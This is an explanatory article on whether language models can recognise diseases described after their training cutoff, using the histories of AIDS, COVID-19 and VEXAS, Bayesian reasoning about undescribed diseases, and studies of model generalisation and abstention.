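# Can language models recognise diseases first described after their training?

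## How new diagnoses enter medicine and what a training cutoff leaves out

Large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage is likely to continue. Patients and doctors ask them medical questions, and researchers test whether they can diagnose a patient from a written description. Most of a model's medical knowledge comes from its training text, which ends at a certain date. After that date, doctors describe new infections, geneticists split one disease into several, and expert committees change diagnostic criteria. Eventually, someone will ask a model about a patient whose disease had not been described anywhere when the model's training text ended.

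People disagree about whether a language model can recognise a disease first described after its training. Some think it can offer only the names in its training text. Others think its clinical reasoning carries over to unfamiliar illnesses, or that the difficulty disappears once the model can search current literature. Knowing how new diagnoses come about, and how long they take to appear in writing, helps in weighing these views.

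### How a model learns and where its text stops

Training starts from a very large collection of web pages, books, journal articles and other documents. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that did come next slightly more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. After enough articles on tuberculosis, the model will put a high probability on the word "tuberculosis" following a description of night sweats, weight loss and a cavity at the top of one lung. This association comes from the many texts in which those words occur together, not from a rule that someone entered.

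Developers then train the model further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers, which mostly affects how it responds and adds fewer facts. After that, they fix the weights and release the model. The training cutoff is the date after which the training data includes little or no text. People go on writing about an event for years after it happens, so a disease first described six weeks before the cutoff may appear in only a handful of documents among billions. A model trained on those documents may be hardly better at recognising the disease than one trained on none.

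The literature on a new disease can grow very quickly, as it did with COVID-19. Chen, Leaman and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Action*, reviewed the text-processing tools that researchers built during the first months of the pandemic. At the start, these tools had very little relevant text to use because the virus and the disease were new. By October 2020, PubMed, the main index of biomedical articles, listed more than fifty thousand publications on COVID-19. Two models with training cutoffs in January and October of that year would have had almost no information about COVID-19 in common, but would have been indistinguishable on most of medicine.

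### How a diagnosis can be new

*From Hume to Wuhan* (Vega, 2021), an essay on machine learning and COVID-19, argues that doctors group symptoms, signs and abnormalities into diseases rather than finding diseases that already exist as objects in nature. One disease can have several causes, and one cause can lead to several diseases. A diagnosis can therefore be new even when nothing about the patients has changed.

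The most familiar source of new diagnoses is a virus or other microbe that had rarely or never infected people before, as with COVID-19. Text written before the outbreak contains nothing about the microbe itself but may contain a good deal about its relatives, which for COVID-19 included the coronavirus that causes SARS.

Doctors can recognise a new syndrome, a set of findings that occur together, long before they know what causes it. They first described AIDS in 1981, about two years before researchers identified the virus responsible.

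A test or a gene can also separate one disease from others. The discoverers of VEXAS syndrome, a severe inflammatory illness of later life, started from genetic data rather than from patients who looked alike. Beck, Ferrada and colleagues (2020), in *Somatic Mutations in UBA1 and Severe Adult-Onset Autoinflammatory Disease*, searched the genetic sequences of 2,560 people, of whom 1,477 had undiagnosed fevers or inflammation and 1,083 had disorders that fitted no category. They looked for damage to genes in the cellular system that attaches a small protein called ubiquitin to other proteins. Three men had mutations at the same point in a gene called UBA1. The researchers then looked for patients who resembled these three, bringing the total to 25. All were men, their median age when the illness began was 64, and ten had died.

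Most of these men already had diagnoses. Fifteen met the criteria for relapsing polychondritis, an inflammation of cartilage, often in the ears and nose. Eight met those for Sweet's syndrome, a skin condition, and six those for myelodysplastic syndrome, a disorder of the bone marrow (some met more than one set). A doctor who wrote "relapsing polychondritis" in such a patient's notes in 2019 was applying the criteria correctly. Such patients were not extremely rare either. According to *Neutrophils take center stage in VEXAS syndrome pathogenesis*, about 1 in 4,000 men over 50 carry a harmful UBA1 variant, although not all of them fall ill. The disease is difficult for a language model trained before it was described, because the older text includes these patients, many of them with confident diagnoses that were correct by the standards of the time. Doctors have the same difficulty even now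 that the disease has a name. *Unveiling the clinical spectrum of relapsing polychondritis* describes patients whose VEXAS is mistaken for treatment-resistant relapsing polychondritis for many years.

An old disease can also have a new cause. Lung scarring from silica dust, long known in miners, appeared in workers cutting engineered stone for kitchen worktops, and certain COVID-19 vaccines set off a rare clotting disorder. Text written before the new cause was known describes the illness well enough but gives no reason to ask about work with engineered stone or a recent vaccination.

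Finally, experts can revise the criteria for a known disease. CDC, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, did this for AIDS once a blood test existed. CDC's *Revision of the Case Definition of Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome for National Reporting* sets out changes that state epidemiologists approved in June 1985. Several more illnesses, including a widespread fungal infection called histoplasmosis, now counted as evidence of AIDS if the patient tested positive. A negative antibody test ruled a patient out, provided that no other test for the virus was positive and the relevant white blood cells were normal. CDC expected to reclassify fewer than 1% of the cases already reported, but a patient with histoplasmosis and a positive test could count as having AIDS under the new rules and not under the old ones. A model whose training text ended before such a revision would give a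 competent-looking answer based on the old rules.

### AIDS from the first report to the name of the virus

The history of AIDS is dated well enough to show how text about a disease accumulates. *Next-Generation Sequencing Reveals Continued Circulation of Rare HIV-1 Subtypes*, a study of samples from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, cites estimates that the main group of HIV-1 originated between 1884 and 1924. The earliest samples from which scientists have recovered viral sequences were collected in Kinshasa in 1959 and 1960. By those estimates, people carried the virus for at least 57 years before anyone published a report of the disease in 1981.

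AIDS was already spreading in the United States before anyone noticed a pattern. CDC later sorted its cases by date of diagnosis and found that the number had roughly doubled every half-year since the second half of 1979. Between October 1980 and May 1981, doctors at three Los Angeles hospitals treated five young men for Pneumocystis pneumonia, a rare lung infection. According to CDC's *First Report of AIDS* (2001), the doctors sent a report to CDC's weekly bulletin in early May. The bulletin published it on 5 June.

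That account, CDC's *Pneumocystis Pneumonia* (1981), is short and almost entirely descriptive. The five men were aged 29 to 36 and did not know one another. Two had died. All five had biopsy-confirmed Pneumocystis pneumonia, thrush and signs of a common virus called cytomegalovirus. An editorial note pointed out that in the United States this pneumonia occurred almost exclusively in people with severely weakened immune systems, and that these men had no evident cause of such weakness. The note raised the possibility of "a cellular-immune dysfunction related to a common exposure". It also discussed whether cytomegalovirus might play a part, without reaching a conclusion. The first peer-reviewed article on the disease came four months later.

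For more than a year, the illness now called AIDS had no settled name. *A Timeline of HIV and AIDS*, the US government's chronology, records that the term "gay cancer" entered public use in July 1981 and that the New York Times first printed "GRID", for gay-related immune deficiency, in May 1982. CDC used a description, "Kaposi's sarcoma and opportunistic infections in previously healthy persons". Kaposi's sarcoma is a rare cancer that many of the patients had. Anyone who searched that year's literature for only one of these terms would have missed much of it.

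CDC's *Update on Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS)*, published on 24 September 1982, gave the disease its name and first case definition. By then CDC had received reports of 593 cases, and 243 of those patients had died. The paper defined a case as an illness at least moderately suggestive of a defect in cell-based immunity, in a person with "no known cause for diminished resistance to that disease". This was unusual for a disease definition because it depended partly on the absence of a known explanation. CDC acknowledged that the definition might miss milder forms of the disease and include some people whose immune systems were fine. Without a test, however, CDC thought it might be the best definition available for counting cases.

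On 20 May 1983 Françoise Barré-Sinoussi and colleagues at the Pasteur Institute in Paris reported a retrovirus that could be the cause of AIDS. On 23 April 1984 the US health secretary announced that Robert Gallo's group at the National Cancer Institute had found the cause, a retrovirus they had given a different name. The US government's chronology dates the licence for the first commercial blood test to 2 March 1985, while the US drug regulator's account (FDA, 2018) dates the public announcement to 4 March. The virus was not named HIV until 1 May 1986, almost five years after the first report of the disease.

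Classifying a disease as described "before" or "after" a model's training cutoff hides how much was known about it at the cutoff. If language models had existed in the early 1980s, one with a cutoff in May 1981 would have had no text on AIDS. One with a cutoff at the end of 1981 would have had some case reports and a guess about immunity, but no name for the disease. A year later, the training data would have included the name and a definition by exclusion, and by the end of 1983 it would also have included a candidate virus, alongside competing explanations.

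### COVID-19, the fast counterpart

With COVID-19 the same steps took weeks. The World Health Organization's chronology (WHO, 2020) begins on 31 December 2019, when its office in China picked up a statement from the Wuhan health authorities about cases of viral pneumonia. On 9 January WHO reported that Chinese authorities had traced the outbreak to a novel coronavirus. It had the virus's genetic sequences by 11 January, and two days later it published a partner laboratory's protocol for detecting the virus. *Detection of 2019 novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV) by real-time RT-PCR* (Corman, Landt and colleagues, 2020) described such a test in a journal on 23 January. WHO named the disease COVID-19 on 11 February.

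| Step | AIDS | Days from first report | COVID-19 | Days from first report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public report | 5 June 1981 | 0 | 31 December 2019 | 0 |
| Lasting name for the disease | 24 September 1982 | 476 | 11 February 2020 | 42 |
| First report of the virus | 20 May 1983 | 714 | 9 January 2020 | 9 |
| Test | 2 March 1985 | 1,366 | 13 January 2020 | 13 |

The dates in the last row are not directly comparable, since the AIDS date is a commercial licence and the COVID-19 date is a published protocol, but the gap is still enormous. The order of events also differs. AIDS was named before its virus was identified, whereas the virus that causes COVID-19 was identified and a test was available before the disease was named. Early COVID-19 papers therefore posed a problem much like that of 1981. As Chen and colleagues note, these papers had to use descriptions because no name was available,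 and the virus was then renamed from 2019-nCoV to SARS-CoV-2 while new variants of the names appeared every week.

Faster publication shortens the period in which no text about a new disease exists. It does not help a model whose weights are already fixed, because that model's training data still ends at its cutoff.

### Out-of-distribution, and three kinds of shift

Engineers call a case out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data they used to train a model. The "distribution" is the pattern of which diseases occur in that data, how often, and with what findings. A model can be accurate on thousands of patients who fit the pattern and badly wrong about one who doesn't, so its past accuracy is no guide to its accuracy on out-of-distribution cases. Patients can depart from the pattern in several ways, which affect the model's accuracy differently.

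The simplest change is in how common a disease is. More Americans were diagnosed with AIDS in 1985 than in all earlier years combined. A doctor relying on 1982 figures would have known what AIDS was but considered the diagnosis too rarely. COVID-19 similarly changed how often some words appeared. Chen and colleagues describe how the names of existing drugs such as remdesivir suddenly became frequent, and how developers had to update their text-processing systems to maintain performance.

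A disease's presentation, or at least its published description, can also change. Among the first 25 patients with VEXAS, 24% had myelodysplastic syndrome. *VEXAS Syndrome* (Templé and Kosmider, 2022) reports 50% in a later French group of 116 patients. It also reports cases in women who have only one X chromosome, though the original group included no women. Some of the difference may come from which clinics contributed patients. Either way, a model whose only source on VEXAS was the discovery paper would be somewhat wrong about who gets the disease.

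The third possibility is that a new class appears. In machine learning, a class is one of the categories a system chooses among, and here the classes are diagnoses. Vega discusses systems that label chest X-rays with one of several lung diseases. Such a system gives each disease on its list a probability, and the probabilities must add up to one. If a patient has a new disease, the system still has to divide all of the probability among the old ones, because it cannot output "I don't know". Better information about how common the listed diseases are, or better descriptions of them, would not help because the right answer is not on the list.

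The three can be hard to tell apart. In early 1981 the sign of a new disease was a known type of pneumonia in people who did not usually get it. A doctor seeing only one such patient could have taken it for an unusual presentation of a familiar disease. The findings of COVID-19 on X-rays and CT scans also overlap with those of other viral infections, including SARS and H1N1 influenza. Vega adds that doctors unaware of the new disease mistook its symptoms for those of a common cold or measles, so both doctors and machines can make this mistake.

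Vega suggests building such systems in two steps, the first listing the abnormalities in the image and the second matching them to diseases. When a new disease arrives, normally only the second step needs changing, because an opacity in the lung looks the same whatever doctors call its cause. Language models aren't cleanly divided in this way, but a training cutoff similarly leaves out the new disease while keeping most of the vocabulary for describing the patient's abnormalities.

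### Naming, describing and noticing

"Recognising" a new disease could mean any of three tasks. A model might name the disease, describe its mechanism or the known diseases most like it without having a name for it, or only detect that no known disease fits the patient.

The June 1981 report on what was later named AIDS described a pneumonia that was not expected in previously healthy men. It suggested that a shared exposure had impaired their cellular immunity, which was broadly right. It could not use the name "AIDS" because CDC had not yet chosen it. In Wuhan, the description "pneumonia of unknown cause" showed that doctors had noticed an illness they could not explain. Genetic sequencing then showed that the virus was related to coronaviruses in bats, and the name COVID-19 came a month later.

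People choose the names of diseases, so a model can't reliably work out a new disease's name by reasoning. WHO says it chose "COVID-19" to avoid referring to a place, an animal or a group of people. A model with a 2019 cutoff could have understood virology perfectly and still not have produced that name except by luck. A test that accepts only the official name would therefore give zero to both "a new coronavirus related to SARS" and "influenza", even though those answers have very different implications for the patient and the people nearby.

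VEXAS suggests that noticing is not the easiest of the three tasks. Most of the men in the first group fitted a known diagnosis, by criteria doctors had used for years. There were hints that the fit was poor. Multiple drugs that normally restrain inflammatory disease had failed in all 25 men. Twenty-four had an anaemia with enlarged red blood cells, and all 18 whose bone marrow the researchers could check had bubble-like spaces in the precursors of their blood cells. But doctors had seen each of these signs in other conditions, and it took a search through 2,560 people's genes to link them. A model could be very good at recognising when no known diagnosis fits and still miss every patient like these.

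### The probability of something not yet described

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes it possible to say when a doctor or a model ought to suspect a new disease. Let D₁, D₂ and so on stand for the known diagnoses, and let N stand for a catch-all, "something not yet described". E stands for the patient's findings. Assume that the patient has exactly one of these. Then:

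P(N | E) = P(E | N) × P(N) ÷ [ P(E | N) × P(N) + Σ P(E | Dᵢ) × P(Dᵢ) ]

P(N) is the prior, the probability that the patient has an undescribed disease, judged before anyone examines them. P(E | N) is the likelihood, the probability of these findings if the disease is undescribed. The sum (Σ) measures how well all the known diagnoses together account for the findings, with common diseases counting for more. The shifts described earlier affect different parts of the formula. A change in how common diseases are alters P(Dᵢ), and a change in how they present alters P(E | Dᵢ). A new class is a disease missing from the list D₁, D₂ and so on, so only N can represent it.

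If there is one patient with an undescribed disease for every thousand with a known one, the prior odds on the catch-all are 1 to 1,000. If a patient's findings are 5 times as likely under the catch-all as under the known diagnoses taken together, the odds rise to 5 to 1,000, which is a probability of 5 ÷ 1,005, or about 0.5%.

The patient almost certainly has a known disease, even though the findings point towards a new one. A doctor or a model that names a known disease for every patient like this one will miss a new disease about once in 200 times. Never suspecting a new disease therefore causes very few errors in ordinary practice and almost none in a test made up of ordinary cases, which is a reason to be careful with high scores on such tests. A new disease would reach even odds in a single patient only if the findings were 1,000 times more likely with it than with a known disease.

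Findings of that strength do occur, mostly because the known diagnoses explain them so badly. In a simple example, only two known diseases are possible, and they are equally common. The findings appear in 1 in 10,000 patients with the first and 1 in 100,000 patients with the second. If the calculation leaves out the catch-all, the first disease gets a probability of 91%, even though it explains the findings very badly, because the second explains them ten times worse. If the catch-all is included at prior odds of 1 in 1,000, and 1 in 20 patients with an undescribed disease would have findings like these, the first disease drops to about 48% and the catch-all is equally likely. The 91% resulted from leaving the catch-all off the list, which is Vega's complaint about the X-ray systems.

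Nobody can set P(N) by counting undescribed diseases or look up P(E | N), since an undescribed disease has no recorded typical findings. The 1 in 20 used above is made up. But a doctor can judge how poorly known diseases explain a patient's illness. The first AIDS report did this when it noted that Pneumocystis pneumonia hardly ever occurs in people with healthy immune systems. The arithmetic also explains why five patients were much stronger evidence of a new disease than one would have been.

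A language model is less constrained than an X-ray classifier because it can write anything, including "this does not match any condition I know of". However, nothing in its training reserves probability for undescribed diseases. How likely it is to write such a sentence depends on how often similar sentences followed similar descriptions in its training text, and on what its developers rewarded afterwards. Published case reports mostly end with a diagnosis, so the training text probably makes such a sentence less likely.

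### Unseen cases and new diseases

Researchers who test models on diagnosis worry that the training data may already include the test cases, so a correct answer could come from memory. They often address this by using patient reports published after the training cutoff. A model cannot have memorised these unseen cases, but the diseases in them were usually first described decades ago. A new disease, by contrast, is one first described or defined after the model's cutoff.

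Whether a report describes a new disease or only an unseen case depends on the model's training cutoff. For a model with a cutoff in early 2020, a 2024 report on a patient with VEXAS describes a new disease. For a model with a cutoff in 2023, the same report is only an unseen case, because the training text could already include the discovery paper, the French group of 116 patients and many individual reports. A 2024 report on a patient with tuberculosis is only an unseen case for both models. Revised criteria fall between the two categories, because the disease is old but the correct answer has changed. Some researchers have measured how models perform when guidelines change.

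Most studies that test models on recent cases use unseen cases of known diseases. A good result is evidence that the model isn't merely reciting its training text, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could recognise a disease missing from that text. To diagnose an unseen case of tuberculosis, the model can match the patient to a description it has met thousands of times, whereas it has no description of a new disease to match.

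## Two views of what a model does with a disease it has never read about

Suppose a model's training text ended in mid-2019, and a doctor gives it the notes of an early COVID-19 patient: five days of fever and dry cough, low oxygen, hazy patches in both lungs on a CT scan and a negative influenza test. Some people expect the model to answer with an older disease, because it has read about no others. Others expect it to work out most of what matters about the illness and to lack only the name. Both views have good arguments and some evidence behind them, though nearly all the evidence comes from tasks other than diagnosing a new disease.

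### The case that a model is limited to its reading

No text from before 2020 contains the name "COVID-19", so a model trained only on such text is unlikely to write it. After the words "the most likely diagnosis is", the model assigns most of the probability to known diseases whose descriptions resemble the patient's case.

Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, tested how far such word associations go. They used 719 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each question describes a patient and offers five diagnoses. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, listed five findings from each description without picking an answer. A program then searched the training text of another language model. It counted how often each candidate diagnosis appeared there, and how often it appeared within 1,000 tokens of each finding. It ranked the candidates with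 a simplified form of Bayes' rule that treats the findings as independent of one another:

score(d) = P(d) × P(x₁ | d) × P(x₂ | d) × … × P(x₅ | d), where P(xᵢ | d) ≈ C(d, xᵢ) ÷ C(d)

C(d) is the number of times diagnosis d appears in the text, C(d, xᵢ) is the number of times it appears near finding xᵢ, and P(d) is its share of the text. One question described a 35-year-old woman with double vision, a drooping eyelid and weakness that worsened after exercise. The counts favoured myasthenia gravis, the correct diagnosis.

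Counting answered 46.7% of all the questions correctly, and OLMo Instruct 7B, a language model trained on the same text, answered 44.1% correctly. With a second collection of text, counting scored 44.5% and a larger model, LLaMA 65B, scored 47.0%. Guessing would score 20%. The counting program uses no knowledge of physiology but did about as well as the language models, as one would expect if they too relied mainly on which words occur together.

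For a disease first described after the text ends, the counts C(d) and C(d, xᵢ) are both zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined. Jia and colleagues add 0.001 to every count to avoid this, but a new disease would then get the same score whatever the patient's findings. The program's confidence also gives little warning that an answer is wrong. When the researchers rescaled the scores of the five options to add up to one, the top option got more than 0.99 in 27.4% of the questions. It was wrong in about four in ten of those, even though the right answer was always among the five.

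However, the language models weren't simply counting. If OLMo had been, it should have got the same questions right as the program did. OLMo and the program were both right on 24.8% of the questions, only a little more than the 20.6% expected if their successes were unrelated. Both language models are also old, and such counts cannot explain why current models score far higher on questions like these.

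Other evidence concerns diseases that are rare in the training text. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which open-source models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt included the relevant findings. *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) traces many model errors on simple medical facts to terms that seldom appear in the medical literature. A model that is unreliable on a disease with a few dozen articles will presumably do worse on one it has never read about.

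The link between how often a term appears in training text and how well a model handles it is loose, though. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) compares the frequency of clinical abbreviations in training text with how well models expand them. The smallest LLaMA model handled some rare abbreviations well and some common ones badly, and larger versions were generally more accurate on both groups. A better model may need fewer examples, but it is harder to say what it would do with none.

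### The problem of induction

Vega's essay on COVID-19 and machine learning makes a more general argument that starts from the philosopher David Hume. In 1739 Hume asked what justifies drawing conclusions about things we have not observed from things we have. Such conclusions assume that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. Past experience can't prove this, because using it as proof already assumes the resemblance.

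Vega treats machine-learning models as devices for this kind of inference. A model trained on examples will do well on new data if they resemble those examples, but in December 2019 new cases of lung disease stopped resembling the old ones. More of the old data would not have helped much. Vega points out that each further example that agrees with a conclusion supports it less than the one before, and that the conclusion can still be wrong however many examples agree. Another million reports of influenza would have made a model better at diagnosing influenza, but they would have contained no information about a virus that nobody had yet caught. Today's language models are trained on far more data than the X-ray classifiers Vega had in mind, but for a new disease the amount of data matters less than the fact that the disease is missing from it.

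Some doctors also mistook COVID-19 for the nearest disease they knew, such as a cold or measles, even though they understood the lungs well. This supports the idea that a model is limited to what it has read.

But some doctors did better. In December 2019, Zhang Jixian, a doctor in China, treated a patient whose CT scan showed changes unlike those of any known viral pneumonia. Vega explains the step from such cases to a new virus as defeasible reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion and withdrawing it if further information counts against it. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will infer that Tweety can fly, then drop the idea on learning that Tweety is a penguin. A doctor who first suspects influenza and drops the idea after a negative test and an odd scan reasons the same way.

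Nothing obviously prevents a language model from doing this when the notes include the test and the scan. But a model answering a single question has only what the doctor typed, whereas the doctors in Wuhan could order the scan, see more patients and send samples for sequencing.

### Finding "COVID-19" in a sentence

Kim and Kang (2021), in *How Do Your Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Models Generalize to Novel Entities?*, tested how well early language models recognise the name of an unfamiliar disease. The task, named entity recognition, is to mark the words in a sentence that name things such as diseases or drugs. Researchers use it to search and sort the medical literature.

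Kim and Kang took BERT, an early language model from Google, and three relatives of it trained on biomedical text (BioBERT, BlueBERT and PubMedBERT). They trained each model to mark disease names, using one of two collections of PubMed text in which people had already marked them, NCBI-disease and BC5CDR. Neither collection included COVID-19. They then drew 5,000 sentences containing "COVID-19" from PubMed abstracts published up to March 2021 and measured recall, the percentage of the name's 5,237 occurrences that a model marked. For comparison, they measured recall on each collection's own test sentences, separating names that appeared in the training sentences from diseases that those sentences did not mention. They also tried a plain dictionary lookup.

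| Model | NCBI-disease: names from training | NCBI-disease: other diseases | NCBI-disease: COVID-19 | BC5CDR: names from training | BC5CDR: other diseases | BC5CDR: COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 95.5 | 84.1 | 45.7 | 93.3 | 73.7 | 3.4 |
| PubMedBERT | 94.5 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 93.1 | 75.7 | 2.2 |
| BERT | 95.0 | 70.7 | 18.7 | 91.5 | 63.4 | 0.8 |
| BlueBERT | 95.9 | 76.7 | 13.8 | 93.2 | 72.7 | 0.8 |
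| Dictionary lookup | 88.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The models did much better than the dictionary on other diseases absent from their training sentences, so they were not just memorising names. But all of them did badly on COVID-19. The best model trained on BC5CDR missed more than 96% of the occurrences, including some in simple sentences, such as one about the "treatment of COVID-19 patients with hypoxia".

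To find out why, Kim and Kang replaced "COVID-19" with "COVID" and changed nothing else in the sentences. BioBERT's recall rose from 45.7% to 85.8% with NCBI-disease training, and from 3.4% to 55.1% with BC5CDR training. The difficulty was mostly the hyphen and the number. In BC5CDR, names of that form, such as "MK-486", belonged to chemicals, but NCBI-disease included a disease written "EA-2". When the researchers changed it to "EA" and retrained BioBERT, recall on COVID-19 fell from 45.7% to 11.2%. When they gave ten diseases in BC5CDR made-up names in the same form as "COVID-19", recall rose from 3.4% to 27.6%. More examples alone helped less, as a third collection with several times as many disease names produced a recall of only 12.7%.

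Kim and Kang tried to make BioBERT rely less on individual words. They recorded how often each word in the training set belonged to a disease name. During training, they combined these frequencies with BioBERT's own predictions, so that BioBERT learned little from words whose label was easy to guess from the word alone. They left the frequencies out during testing. Recall on COVID-19 rose only from 45.7% to 47.3%, though it rose more for some other oddly named conditions (from 71.1% to 90.0% for "precocious puberty"). But overall performance on the standard tests slipped, and BioBERT sometimes marked fragments such as "Loss of" as diseases.

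The recall of 3.4% makes these results look more favourable to the first view than they are. The models failed for a reason that had little to do with medicine, and after the NCBI-disease training they usually marked "COVID", which was not in their training sentences either. They are also pre-2022 models, far smaller than current ones, and can only label words. Their task is easier than diagnosis because the disease name is already in the sentence, whereas a doctor's notes on a patient with a new disease contain no name to mark. Still, Kim and Kang showed that a model can score around 90% on a standard test while relying on patterns that fail with a new disease.

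### The case that a diagnosis can be built from parts

One of Vega's examples supports the opposing view. Someone who predicts the next US president only from the sex of past presidents will give a woman no chance of winning, while someone who also knows how parties choose their candidates will give her a reasonable one. Knowing how outcomes come about lets people allow for one that has never happened, and medicine has a great deal of this knowledge.

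The patient at the start of this section fell ill over five days, which makes an infection or a poisoning more likely than a cancer. Hazy patches in both lungs explain the low oxygen. The negative test makes influenza less likely, and if two colleagues fell ill a few days after him, the illness may well be passing from person to person. A model with a mid-2019 cutoff will have read about each of these inferences many times. It might combine them into "probably a contagious viral pneumonia, and not influenza; isolate the patient and sequence the virus". That answer lacks the disease's name but contains most of what a hospital would need that day. The first report of AIDS was a description of roughly this kind.

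The first step is to recognise a disease's individual signs and symptoms, and software from before the pandemic could do that for COVID-19 once adapted. In *COVID-19 SignSym*, Wang, Abu-el-Rub and colleagues (2021) adapted CLAMP, a general program for extracting information from doctors' notes. No public collection of COVID-19 patients' records existed, so they used older intensive care notes, reasoning that doctors had recorded all of the disease's symptoms before. They compiled 55 signs and symptoms, with 3,213 ways of writing them, from the World Health Organization's case form and other lists, and added rules for phrases that the program misread. They released the first version on 10 May 2020.

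Wang and colleagues adjusted the program on 100 of the older notes and tested it on another 100. The share of relevant symptoms it found rose from 78.1% to 99.2%, and its F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, rose from 0.846 to 0.972. They found that notes on similar illnesses such as influenza were useful for a disease with hardly any notes of its own. The program was less reliable on notes from a medical practice in Houston, where it first found 82% of the symptoms, partly because people there used different wording. It also matched the "flu" in "flu shot". After the team adjusted it on 25 local notes, it found 98.4%. *An Aberration Detection-Based Approach for Sentinel Syndromic Surveillance of COVID-19* describes a similar reuse of another existing program, MedTagger, with symptoms taken from the literature in early March 2020.

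A cough in a COVID-19 patient's notes looks much like a cough in anyone else's, so it is not surprising that this worked. But doctors, not the software, had worked out which symptoms went together, and Wang and colleagues gave the software the doctors' list.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis by Composition*, go a step further, with CT scans of the liver. Their system is close to the two-step design that Vega suggested in 2021. They trained a model to locate 40 visible findings, such as low density or a bright rim, and never trained it to output a disease. For each disease, a fixed rule lists the findings that must all be present in the same place. The rule combines the model's probabilities, a₁, a₂ and so on, with a "soft minimum":

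S = Σ aᵢ × exp(−10aᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(−10aᵢ)

S is a weighted average that gives the smallest value the most weight, so a single missing finding is enough to rule the disease out. If two findings have a probability of 0.9 and a third has 0.1, their ordinary average is 0.63, but S is about 0.10.

To add a disease, a radiologist only has to write down its findings. For example, Hou and colleagues defined a liver abscess as a cystic lesion with a bright rim in the arterial phase of the scan, and the model had seen no abscesses in training. The system detected and located diseases left out of its training significantly better than the methods they compared it with. This is good evidence that a diagnosis can be built from individual findings. But the definition of an abscess came from published criteria, which don't exist in the first weeks of a new disease. A new disease might also produce a finding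 that isn't among the 40 findings.

### Whether language models can assemble the parts themselves

For a disease that nobody has defined, the model would have to combine the facts as well. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) tested models on a related task, judging combinations of a drug, a dose and a medical condition. All but one of the models scored at least 96% on separate questions about the facts involved. When they had to put the facts together, average accuracy was 4%, and the best result, from DeepSeek-R1, was 19%. OpenAI's o3 scored zero in at least one version of the test. Accuracy that low suggests that the models were repeating the same mistake rather than guessing. These models are well over a year old, and newer ones may not make that mistake.

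*EarlyDx* (2026), which tests models on what doctors knew when a patient was admitted from the emergency department, reports that current models "extract diagnoses rather than infer them", meaning they do better when the notes already contain the diagnosis. The notes of a patient with a new disease don't contain it.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*. They took four open models with 70 billion parameters and trained them further on hospital notes (fine-tuning), calling the resulting models ConfiDx. The full set of notes covered 18 diseases of the heart, liver and hormonal system. The researchers used the 17,057 notes on twelve of these diseases for fine-tuning. They held back the other six diseases, which had only 409 notes, to test ConfiDx on diseases that the fine-tuning had not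 covered.

ConfiDx had to name the disease from notes with the diagnosis removed and judge whether the notes contained enough evidence to confirm it. To create uncertain cases, Zhou and colleagues took half of the notes and hid some of the evidence that the official diagnostic criteria require.

On the six held-back diseases, the four versions of ConfiDx gave the correct diagnosis in 26.3% to 29.4% of notes, a relative improvement of 28% to 42% over the same models before fine-tuning. Their recognition of uncertainty improved more, with the average score rising from 0.046 to 0.471. On the twelve diseases that the fine-tuning covered, these scores ranged from 0.594 to 0.658. So checking evidence against criteria largely carried over to diseases left out of the fine-tuning. The models' diagnoses were still poor, whereas specialists who read 200 of the held-back notes diagnosed 162 correctly.

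None of the six diseases held back from fine-tuning was new, and the base models had already been trained on an enormous amount of text before fine-tuning began. Zhou and colleagues chose only diseases that had a code in the standard international classification and clear published criteria, and the notes came from patients treated between 2008 and 2019. One of the base models, LLaMA 3.1, came out in 2024. Its training text will have included encyclopaedia entries and journal articles about these diseases, and probably the guidelines themselves. Zhou and colleagues draw much the same conclusion when they attribute the result to the models' "internal knowledge".

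*GraphDx* (2026) describes an experiment with the same limitation. Its diagnostic system combines a language model with a graph of medical knowledge, and the researchers tried it on patients whose disease they had left out of the graph. The system scored 7.65 out of 10, against 6.66 for the language model alone, and spent about 23% less on tests. The graph helped it choose tests sensibly, which could be valuable with a new disease too. But the final diagnosis relied on what the language model had learned in training, which probably included the disease.

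### Where the two views part

Both sides expect a model to cope with unseen cases of known diseases and to fail to name a disease that had no name when it was trained. They disagree about whether it can describe a new disease correctly. People who think a model is limited to its reading expect the description to be wrong too, since the model will describe whichever old disease it has diagnosed. Those who think reasoning carries over expect the description to be reasonably accurate. Whether accuracy falls after the cutoff therefore separates the two views only if the test uses new diseases and gives credit for correct descriptions, so comparing cases of familiar diseases from before and after the cutoff can't settle the question. Tests with invented diseases, or with models trained only on old text, come closer to being fair.

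They also disagree about whether a model will abstain when nothing fits. The evidence so far mostly shows that models rarely abstain without special training. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, took a multiple-choice medical test that allowed it to decline to answer. Without worked examples in the prompt, it declined 2.7% of the time. On altered versions of the questions, its accuracy dropped from about 65% to 50%, yet it declined only 7.2% of the time. ConfiDx suggests that this is partly a habit that training can change. However, ConfiDx learned to notice when the notes lacked evidence for a known disease. With a new disease, the notes may be complete, and the model has to notice that every known disease explains them badly. In terms of Bayes' rule, it has to assign an appropriate probability to the catch-all. Abstaining more often is also not enough.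 If one patient has a new disease for every thousand with a known one, a model that flags 5% of the patients with known diseases will produce about 50 false alarms for each real case, even if it never misses one.

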